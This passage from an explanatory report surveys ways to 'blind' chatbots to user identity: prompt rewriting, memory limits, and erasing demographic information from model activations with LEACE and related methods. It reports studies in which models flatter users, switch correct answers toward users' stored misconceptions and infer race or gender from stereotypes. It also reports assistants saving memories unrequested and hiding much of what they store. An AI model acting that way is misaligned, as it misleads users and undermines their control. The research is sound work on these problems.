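| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Instruction to ignore identity | Rewritten prompt | Reduction from plain prompt to rewritten prompt |
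|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 89% |
| AmbigQA | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 73% |
| StrongReject | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 57% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize this as 77% less bias than plain prompting and 45% less than prompt-based defences. The 45% figure doesn't match their detailed results, in which rewriting left about 69% less bias than the instruction did. They may have meant percentage points, since across all the results the instruction cut bias by 33% and rewriting cut it by 79%, a gap of 46 points.

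Nearly all of the instruction's success comes from gpt-oss-20B on MMLU-Pro, where the instruction lowered PB from 4.48 with plain prompts to 0.61. The other eleven combinations of model and benchmark had little bias to begin with, roughly 0.7 percentage points on average. Across them, the instruction made no net difference, while rewriting still cut bias by about 70%.

Rewriting barely changed accuracy. Llama 3.3 scored 80.5% on TruthfulQA with rewritten prompts and 80.3% on prompts that had never mentioned an identity. On MMLU-Pro the scores were 50.8% and 51.0%. But Zhang and colleagues had added the identity sentence to questions that didn't need it, so removing it restored the original question. The result is weak evidence about how rewriting affects accuracy in cases like the baker's, where a detail is part of the problem.

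Two members of Zhang's team also checked 500 rewritten TruthfulQA prompts by hand and agreed with 98.8% of the rewrites. The pipeline sometimes removed too much and sometimes too little. It removed "woman" from a question about what a woman's short hair means, and it kept "I am a full-time worker" before a question about Americans' working hours, apparently because the topics were related.

Huang and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite prompts. A rewrite scored −1 if it contained any unneeded sensitive detail. Otherwise, it scored higher the more needed details it kept, with a penalty for length. When they removed the penalty for leaks, the share of everyday rewrites containing an unneeded detail rose from 8% to about 50%. When they removed the reward for keeping needed details, the share of those details that survived in medical questions fell from 71% to 30%. Rewriters can also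 add details. Across the methods they compared, 7.2% of rewrites contained sensitive details absent from the original. For example, one rewrite of a question about a child who suddenly turned pale added a pet Chihuahua. For blinding, an invented detail could be worse than a real one, because the chatbot would adapt its answer to something untrue about the user.

### What survives rewriting

Zhang and colleagues designed their pipeline for identities that users state outright, so it isn't meant to mark the flour sacks in the baker's question, although they hint at her job. It might also miss a first name in her signature, or phrasing that suggests where she grew up. The graders that penalized informal English responded to this kind of cue. A rewriter could put her whole message into standard English, but that could change what she meant.

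Ordinary facts can also signal identity. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The models' decisions still differed by race. Deleting the college would hide this cue but also remove information that an employer may legitimately want.

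From a single cleaned prompt, the two models that Zhou and colleagues used as attackers recovered at most 8% of the deleted details, but these hints add up over a long history. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had agreed to donate them. Of 1,242,109 messages, 34.5% contained personal information. People mostly revealed themselves through context. A quarter of the messages with personal information concerned work or education, while only 1.5% mainly disclosed an age and 0.3% a gender. Half the users had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

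Zaman and Garimella then removed messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They gave the remaining messages of 1,057 users to Llama 3.3 70B and asked it to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country. They checked its answers against survey responses and platform records.

| Group | Users | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 50% |
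| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always naming the most common group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed members of a group and false additions to it. The model's advantage on gender is smaller in plain accuracy, at about 76% compared with 66% for always answering "male". The country result may partly reflect obvious clues, since Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese and the paper leaves it unclear whether place names remained in the messages.

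Among users whom the model identified correctly and consistently, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages to infer gender or country, but 70% to infer age.

Zaman and Garimella also read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions. The model assumed that people who asked technical questions were men, that technically skilled people were Westerners, that people fluent in English were Americans, and that people with current interests were young. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but its errors were consistent with them. When the model named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases. The users were mostly young and comfortable with technology, so the figures may not apply to other populations.

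After stated personal details are deleted from a prompt, a chatbot may still guess the user's attributes, and its guesses could be less accurate. If a 58-year-old woman who runs a bakery asks about oven wiring and accounting software, the model may treat her as a younger man, a mistake that stating her age and gender would have corrected.

### What this means for persuasion

None of the rewriting studies above measured whether people changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of answers, and Huang and colleagues measured privacy and usefulness. A direct test would compare how far people's opinions moved in the same persuasive conversations with and without the rewriting step.

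The closest evidence concerns sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Christian and Mazor gave two models both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, and varied which side was the user's. Both models strongly favoured the user's side. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side. When "my side" and "their side" were replaced with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", a fresh copy of the model couldn't tell which side was the user's. Showing that copy's verdict to the original model reduced its favouritism but didn't eliminate it, because the original model was more likely to accept verdicts that suited the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of those and 76% of the others. The blinded copy's answer should therefore go straight to the user, without passing through a model that knows which side is theirs.

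*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) checks models for bias by prompting a model to rewrite a conversation without the user's opinion, names, pronouns or group memberships. It then compares a fresh copy's reply to the rewritten conversation with the original reply. Removing opinions matters for persuasion because a model can use a person's opinion to prepare for their objections.

Rewriting would probably reduce persuasion only slightly, since supplying personal information added 0.43 percentage points in the UK experiments and a model can still infer some of what a rewriter deletes. The relevance test also keeps some of the details most useful to a manipulator. If the baker tells the lender's chatbot that a bank turned her down last year, the test should keep that fact because it is relevant to any honest advice about a loan, but a sales pitch would also exploit her worry about it.

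Zhang's pipeline has an optional final step that could reintroduce targeted persuasion. The step gives the model the user's identity again so the model can adjust how it presents the neutral answer, then checks that the meaning hasn't changed. In the published test, this step only made explanations easier or harder to read, but a check on meaning might miss a more urgent tone.

Who runs the rewriter also matters. A lender that wants to sell loans has little reason to hide its customers' weak points from its own chatbot. Huang and colleagues put the rewriter on the user's device, where it removes personal details from the request before any company sees it. The baker could use such a tool without the lender's cooperation, though it couldn't remove what the lender already has in her account.

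## Limiting what the assistant remembers

A rewriter on the baker's device cleans only the message she is about to send, so any notes the assistant has kept from her earlier chats still reach the model. The second blinding technique limits what the assistant keeps about a user and when it passes that information to the model.

### How memory works

A language model's weights stay the same from one chat to the next, so it remembers nothing by itself and depends on the text that the operator's software adds to the prompt. That text takes three main forms:

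- **Saved facts** are short statements such as "owns a bakery". ChatGPT keeps them until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*.
- **A condensed profile** summarizes many conversations. For ChatGPT, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks useful information out of the user's chat history, as Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes.
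- **Retrieved chats** are passages from old conversations that resemble the new question. The software turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and h, and scores the match as (q · h) / (‖q‖ ‖h‖), which reaches 1 when the two lists point the same way. The few passages with the highest scores go into the prompt.

Many assistants skip the matching step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the software puts every stored fact into the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. The model would then read a note about the baker's back pain even when the baker asks about bread flour.

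Suppose the assistant has stored three notes about a user. A bank turned her down last year, lifting flour sacks hurts her back, and she believes longer loans cost less. She now asks whether to borrow $40,000 over five years or ten.

| Limit on memory | What the model receives along with her question |
|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing, not even her previous message |
| One session only | Whatever she has written since she opened this chat |
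| Separation by topic | The two notes about loans, but not the one about her back |
| Release only when relevant | The notes that the software rates as relevant, probably the same two |
| Deletion by the user | Every note that she hasn't found and removed |

Her belief about long loans is wrong. At 10% interest, spreading the loan over ten years cuts her monthly payment from $850 to about $530, but it raises the total interest from about $11,000 to about $23,400. An assistant that goes along with her belief would cost her more than $12,000. Separating notes by topic and releasing them by relevance would both still give the assistant this note, because it concerns her question.

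### Two weeks of real use

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether information from earlier conversations makes models more sycophantic. They had 38 students at US colleges use a GPT-4.1 Mini chatbot for two weeks, for anything they would normally ask a chatbot. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without the students' conversations in the prompt. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault, and in all ten the readers had blamed the person asking. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and matched the majority verdict of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

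Some prompts contained a student's full conversations, and others contained a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without any context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | With the student's conversations | With the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
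| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

When a user was in the wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with them about 75% of the time with a memory profile, compared with 30% without one. The profile may not have caused all of the increase, because the prompt that included it also told the model to personalize its answer. Llama's result for full conversations is less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish for 38% of the conversations, which Jain and colleagues excluded.

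The study also tested conversations unrelated to the student, assembled from a public collection of chats about facts and writing tasks. These raised sycophancy by 15 percentage points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Some of the extra agreement therefore comes from having any long conversation in the prompt. Deleting user attributes from that text wouldn't remove this effect, but starting a new session would. The students' gender and politics did not significantly affect how much the context increased agreement, so hiding them would probably have helped little.

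Mirroring of political views followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversations. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a 4-point scale. On average, adding the conversations made no significant difference. Each model also described the student's politics from the conversations, and the students rated the accuracy of those descriptions. When a description was very accurate, the explanations came a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when the model declined to guess. A model can only mirror views it can infer, so withholding the conversations that reveal them should prevent this kind of sycophancy.

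The students' history was short, and Jain and colleagues built the profiles with a simple prompt because they had no access to commercial memory features. Their finding that the effect varies fits a larger comparison of nine frontier models, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026). In that comparison, personalization increased the models' emotional alignment with users, but its effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing.

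### Why notes can do more harm than the full conversation

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well* that storing a few notes from a conversation often made answers worse, although notes seem safer than the whole conversation because they contain less about the user. Their test, MIST, uses 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas, all with answer keys. For each item, a model played a user who held a plausible misconception and discussed the item with an assistant over eight turns.

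Five models then answered the original questions. In one condition they saw the full chat, and in the others only notes extracted from it by one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. For the questions that a model got right without any history, Bensal and colleagues counted how often it switched to the answer that the user's misconception favoured. The table gives the switch rates for the moral dilemmas.

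| Model | Full chat | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The gaps were much smaller on science and medicine. GPT-5.2 switched answers on 4.9% of those questions with the full chat and on 6.4% to 7.8% with notes. Across both sets, notes caused more switches than the full chat in 29 of 30 comparisons. Adopting a user's moral norm is less clearly an error than adopting a wrong medical fact, so the moral results may overstate the harm. However, each norm in the test favoured an action that the answer key marks as immoral.

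The main cause seems to be what the notes leave out. Suppose the baker says that a longer loan is cheaper, and the assistant explains that she would pay more than twice the interest. The full chat contains both the mistake and the correction, but a memory system that saves "user believes longer loans are cheaper" passes only the mistake to a later model.

Bensal and colleagues tested this by changing how the simulated assistant responded to the misconception. With Zep, which appears to store the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 24.8% of moral dilemmas after a supportive assistant and 15.7% after a critical one. With Mem0, which draws mainly on what the user says, the rates were 43.7% and 42.1%. The Mem0 rate fell to 6.9% only when the user also admitted the mistake, because the admission was in the user's own words. When the model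 had first got a moral dilemma wrong, notes of a user's correct belief led it to the right answer most of the time.

The wording around the notes also mattered, but less than the content. A separate experiment, again on the moral dilemmas, gave the model either the full chat or notes, with either a minimal prompt or the usual memory prompt. With the full chat, the model switched 12.6% of the time under the minimal prompt and 21.4% under the memory prompt. With notes, it switched 27.7% of the time under the minimal prompt and 31.2% under the memory prompt.

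Keeping what both speakers said made the model switch less often. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2's switch rate was 41.0% with Mem0's notes, 20.3% when Mem0 also saved the assistant's statements, and 12.8% with a summary of both sides at 15% to 25% of the original length. Neither change lowered accuracy on a separate test of recalling facts from long dialogues. When the researchers replaced the notes with summaries of different lengths, they found no significant link between how much a summary compressed the chat and how often the model switched.

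Full histories can still be harmful despite these results. The simulated chats were short, and two weeks of real conversation raised sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout by 25 percentage points.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that profiles did more damage than retrieved chats in PRISK, its test of 13 models. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, gender, income level, health, emotional state and preferences. The researchers wrote the old chats to be related to each question but contain nothing that helped answer it. They scored the models on three measures from 0 to 100, where higher means less distortion. The table shows the average scores across the 13 models.

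| Measure | No user information | Retrieved chats | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves irrelevant personal details out | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Includes the options this user would find useful | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Stays neutral towards the user's opinions | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

With both kinds of information, the scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. The comparison somewhat favours retrieval, because a filter first decided whether a question needed old chats, so some retrieval prompts may have contained none. A language model did much of the scoring, and human annotators agreed with 84% to 90% of the judgements they checked.

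Preferences had a large effect on neutrality. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the responses flipped to the opposite side. Deleting age and gender from profiles but keeping the user's opinions would therefore leave a major cause of sycophancy in place. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues also found that personalized models sometimes answered factual questions in line with the user's history instead of the truth.

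### Filters and instructions

Notes can also distort answers on unrelated topics. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration. The assistant's notes mention that the user nearly drowned and now fears deep water, so the model warns the user about the phobia instead of just recommending films. They call this cross-domain leakage and distinguish it from memory-induced sycophancy, in which a user's stored belief or self-image sways an answer that should be objective. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues found a more dangerous version of the problem, in which harmless personal notes led models to treat harmful requests as legitimate.

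*PersistBench* tests 18 models on questions that each come with 4 to 16 notes. It has 200 cases that test for leakage, 200 that test for sycophancy and 100 in which a good answer needs the notes. The median model failed 53% of the leakage cases and 97.8% of the sycophancy cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% and 59%.

These rates are a poor guide to how often memory goes wrong in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. With one answer per case, the median failure rates were about 28% and 87%. Still, the notes caused most of the failures. In a sample of the sycophancy cases, swapping in notes from an unrelated case cut failure rates from 59–100% to 6–42%. Five models that received no notes failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average.

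The researchers then tried releasing only relevant notes. Under the strictest matching threshold, leakage failures fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But the software withheld so much that models failed 97% of the cases that needed the notes, up from 20%. When a second language model chose the notes instead, leakage failures fell from 50% to 31% and failures on the cases that needed the notes rose from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy barely changed. That makes sense if the note that misleads the model is also relevant to the question, as with the baker's belief about long loans.

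Pulipaka and colleagues tested several memory instructions on five models. The simplest told the model to ignore all memories by default, while the most detailed told it to separate relevant notes from irrelevant ones and warned against treating the user's beliefs as facts. The detailed prompt balanced safety and usefulness better on average, but most of that gain came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three models remained highly sycophantic.

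Instructions stop models from mentioning irrelevant details more reliably than they stop them from deferring to users' beliefs. Wang and colleagues also found this difference when they had models first consider whether they needed the user's information. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The neutrality scores of the five models they tested rose too, but only to between 21 and 56, compared with 52 to 100 when the models had no user information. In Bensal and colleagues' test, a warning that notes might contain opinions or misconceptions lowered GPT-5.2's switch rate on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 26.5%, a smaller drop than either of their changes to the notes produced.

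### Agreement is not persuasion

All of these experiments measure how far a model moves towards its user. None measured persuasion, which is how far the user moves towards the position the model argues for. Gemini's 45-point rise therefore can't be compared with the 0.43 percentage points that personal information added in the UK persuasion experiments, and it doesn't show that limiting memory would make a model less persuasive.

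The UK figure doesn't settle the question either, because those models knew much less about each person than an assistant could learn over months of use. A direct test would give a persuasive model an assistant's real stored memories about only half of the participants, then compare how much opinions changed in each half.

Sycophancy and salesmanship can also conflict. If the baker doubts that she needs a loan, a lender's chatbot that agrees with her will lose the sale. But if she already leans towards a ten-year loan and the lender earns more from the longer term, the chatbot can sell it to her just by agreeing. In that case, memory limits could protect her without making the model worse at changing minds. They could also keep the lender's chatbot from seeing the note about the bank that turned her down.

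### What users can control

ChatGPT and Claude now offer most of the limits in the table of the baker's notes. ChatGPT users can read and correct a written summary of what the assistant remembers, as Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) explains. Some replies also show an icon listing the sources used to personalize them, although OpenAI says the list may be incomplete.

According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it. To remove a fact, a user has to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* points out that switching memory off leaves old chats in place, and ChatGPT can draw on them again if the user switches it back on.

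ChatGPT's temporary chats limit memory to one session, but only in one of their two modes. They originally used no memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Users now choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before they start, according to OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ*. A personalized temporary chat can use existing memories but doesn't create new ones, so a user who expects a blind assistant could get one that already has information about them.

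Claude comes closer to blinding by attribute. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, its memory is on by default, but it doesn't save information about subjects such as health, race, religion, politics or gender identity unless the user allows it. It also keeps a separate memory for each project, so the baker could separate her questions by topic, with loans in one project and health in another. Neither setting would necessarily stop Claude from saving her mistaken belief about long loans.

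Audits suggest that users have less control than these menus imply. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries and found that 96% were saved without a detectable request from the user. The study looked for trigger words such as "remember" or "save", so it may have missed requests phrased in other ways. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memory updates, and contrasted it with OpenAI's statement that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

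Users also can't see everything that an assistant has stored. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) compared what five assistants displayed on their memory pages with what they revealed when questioned. ChatGPT's page showed 39.8% of the personal attributes in the test, Replika's showed 38.6% and Claude's showed 25.3%, while those of Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot showed none. The share revealed by asking "what do you remember about me" ranged from 6% for Claude to 42% for Replika. Questions about specific attributes revealed more than the memory pages or the general question.

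The baker therefore can't rely on deletion, because she can only delete the notes she can find. If OpenAI's description is accurate, an unpersonalized temporary chat would protect her better, since it leaves out even the notes she doesn't know about.

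## Erasing demographic information inside the model

An unpersonalized temporary chat keeps old notes about the baker away from the model, but her new message can still reveal her age or gender. The third blinding technique leaves that message intact and edits the model's activations, which requires access to the model's internals. A lender that runs an open model on its own computers could make the edit itself, but a lender that rents a model would depend on the company that built it to do so.

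### Linear erasure

The probes in the dashboard study were linear classifiers, which predict an attribute from a weighted sum of the activations. Linear erasure changes the activations so that no linear classifier can learn to predict the attribute. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the exact condition for this and the smallest edit that achieves it.

"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute from a model's activations if, and only if, every group has the same average activations. A linear classifier multiplies activations by weights and adds the results, so its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activations. If women and men have the same average activations, the classifier gives both groups the same average score, whatever its weights. The best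 it can do is make the same guess about everyone, such as "50% likely to be a woman". The proof covers all convex losses, a broad class of penalties for wrong guesses that includes the standard one for training classifiers.

Many edits would make the averages equal, including deleting the activations altogether. LEACE is the edit that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

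r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

- **x** is the list of activations at one point in the text, and **r(x)** is the edited list.
- **E[x]** is the average of x over a set of example texts with known attributes.
- **W** is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It equals (Σ^½)⁺, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of numbers varies together.
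- **P** keeps only the part of the whitened activations that correlates with the attribute. It equals (WC)(WC)⁺, where C holds the covariance between each activation and each group label.
- **⁺** marks the pseudoinverse, which reverses a matrix as far as possible, so W⁺ undoes the whitening.

From right to left, the formula subtracts the average from x, whitens the result, isolates the part that correlates with the attribute, undoes the whitening and subtracts that part from the original x.

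Suppose a tiny model has only two activations, and four people have written to it.

| User | Original activations | After LEACE | After setting the first number to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Second woman | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| First man | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Second man | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The women's average is (1, 0) and the men's is (−1, 0). A linear classifier that subtracts the second number from the first scores both women 1 and both men −1, so it identifies everyone correctly.

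The first number has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so W is the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3), divided by √5. P keeps only the part of the whitened activations along the direction (2, −1). For the first woman, whitening turns (2, 1) into (1.34, 0.45), and P keeps (0.89, −0.45). Undoing the whitening gives (1, 0), and subtracting that from (2, 1) leaves (1, 1). After the same steps for everyone else, each woman has the same activations as one of the men.

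Setting the first number to zero would also hide gender, but it would do more damage. LEACE moves every user by a distance of 1. Zeroing the first number moves two users by 2 and the others not at all, which doubles the average squared distance. It also erases the first number entirely, whereas LEACE keeps the part that varies with the second.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on activations from BERT, an older Google language model, as it processed short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. After LEACE, linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier trained to predict profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly classified men and women in the same profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points.

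Retraining the profession classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap between men and women returned to 15.8 points. This is probably because LEACE equalizes the averages for all women and all men, but not for female and male nurses. A classifier can therefore satisfy LEACE's guarantee and still treat men and women differently within a profession.

### Erasing at every layer

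Information erased at one layer of a chat model may reappear in later layers. Suppose the lender erases gender from the activations after layer 10. The activations still represent the words "my husband", so layer 11 can infer again that the writer is probably a woman. Later layers are also nonlinear, so they can convert traces of gender that a linear classifier misses into a form it can detect.

Fitting a separate LEACE edit to each layer of the original model may not solve this. Each edit changes what the later layers compute, so their edits no longer match the activations they receive. Belrose and colleagues propose concept scrubbing, which fits the edits in order:

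1. Take the activations that enter the first layer for a set of labelled texts, and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply this edit immediately.
3. Run the edited activations through the layer, and fit a new edit to the result.
4. Repeat until the last layer.

Iterative nullspace projection, a method that predates LEACE, removed one direction after another until a linear classifier could no longer detect the attribute. To erase parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from one layer of BERT, it removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and still left some of the information readable. Belrose and colleagues say that applying it at several layers would turn a model's output into gibberish.

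"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" tests concept scrubbing on seven language models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters, erasing part-of-speech information. It measures how many bits each model needs to predict each byte of text, where fewer is better. LLaMA-30B needed 0.62 bits before scrubbing and 1.96 afterwards. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62, so the damage came from losing the grammatical information. Pythia-12B went from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 needed to predict words from their frequency alone.

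Gender matters much less than grammar for predicting the next word, so erasing gender information from a model would probably harm its predictions far less. Belrose and colleagues call for tests that erase narrower concepts and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

Scrubbing a user attribute also raises a labelling problem. Software can label each word as a noun or a verb, but an attribute such as "58 years old" applies to the user rather than to any particular word in her message. Karvonen and Marks note that such word-by-word labels are often unavailable, and Arora and colleagues observed that a model's inferences about its user have no fixed position in the text.

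### What a nonlinear probe can still read

LEACE can leave large differences between groups whose averages are equal. Suppose that, after erasure, one activation is −1 or 1 for women and −3 or 3 for men. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing left to remove. A nonlinear probe can still identify everyone by squaring the activation, which gives 1 for every woman and 9 for every man. Even a simple rule that labels everyone above 2 a man would be right about three of the four values. LEACE doesn't rule this out because its guarantee covers the loss that training minimizes, not accuracy.

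*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) measured how much demographic information nonlinear probes could recover after LEACE and after stronger methods. One of its datasets, DIAL, has 176,000 tweets labeled for race and for happy or sad sentiment. The race label records whether a tweet is in African-American English or Standard American English, so it describes the writer's dialect and not necessarily their race. Another, Bias in Bios, has about 400,000 biographies of the kind that Belrose and colleagues used. Chance accuracy is 50% for race in DIAL and 53.5% for gender in Bias in Bios.

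| Erasure method | Race guessed from tweets | Sentiment accuracy | Gender guessed from biographies | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 75.8% | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 84.5% | 75.7% | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then density matching | 57.2% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 65.5% |

LEACE barely hindered the nonlinear probes. FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train small neural networks to edit the activations, brought them close to chance. So did density matching, the new method in the paper, which makes the groups' whole distributions alike instead of only their averages. It searches for a projection, an edit that discards some directions and keeps the rest, that minimizes

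D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are the edited activations of two members of one group, b and b′ are the edited activations of two members of the other, and k measures how similar two lists of activations are. D is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the example with −1, 1, −3 and 3, D would be above zero even though the averages match. For the results in the table, Saillenfest and Lemberger kept 15 of 300 dimensions for the tweets and 150 of 768 for the biographies. Keeping more dimensions preserves more useful information but makes the attribute easier to read from the activations.

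Thorough erasure reduced accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points on sentiment but by 15 to 29 points on profession. The tweets were balanced by race and sentiment, so a model could lose information about dialect and still detect sentiment. Gender and profession are closely linked in the biographies, so removing everything that hints at gender also removes much of what distinguishes a nurse from a surgeon.

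Guerner, Liu and colleagues explain in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) why correlations make perfect erasure so destructive. In a hypothetical language where "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, removing the direction for singular and plural from a model's activations would leave the choice of verb, which reveals the same information. Hiding that information completely would mean erasing the verb too. Similarly, a model with no readable trace of a user's gender could still treat people who ask about bread differently from people who ask about engines, and this would mostly divide users by gender.

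Some concepts are easier to isolate than others. In real language models, Guerner and colleagues found that a single direction held much of the information about whether an English verb was singular or plural. In two models, changing that direction let them control which form the model wrote. The same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no edit can preserve the useful content of activations and also defeat every nonlinear probe. But a probe can recover information that the model doesn't use, so the results on tweets and biographies can't settle whether linear erasure would change a chatbot's answers. Those results come from small classifiers applied to fixed vectors, and no model wrote a reply.

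### Steering and erasing

Steering also edits activations, but it pushes them towards a chosen group. For example, a model's activations might average 5 along a "female" direction for women and 1 for men.

| Edit | Average woman | Average man |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by +4 | 9 | 5 |
| Ablation, which sets the value to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Affine editing, which sets the value to the midpoint | 3 | 3 |

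Steering shifts everyone but leaves the gap of 4 between the groups intact. Ablation and affine editing both close it. However, ablation puts everyone below the average man, which could make the model treat all users as very male or disrupt its processing with unusual values. Affine editing avoids this by moving everyone to a point between the groups.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used steering to correct stereotyped guesses about users. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 14,000 simulated conversations covering 13 groups: four ages, three genders, four races and two levels of socioeconomic status. Each simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating one attribute, and then spoke with the model for six more rounds. The users asked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically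 linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions that stated an attribute or gave no information about it, which separates stated facts from stereotypes. The probes in the dashboard study could not distinguish between the two, because its invented users had mostly expressed their attributes through stereotypes.

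When users did not state their demographics, all three models inferred them from stereotypes. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The models hardly ever named the stereotyped group when the user asked "What is my race?", so a direct question would rarely have revealed the inference. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

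When a user's interests matched a stereotype of another group, Gemma's probe often predicted that group instead of the one the user had stated. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, it predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

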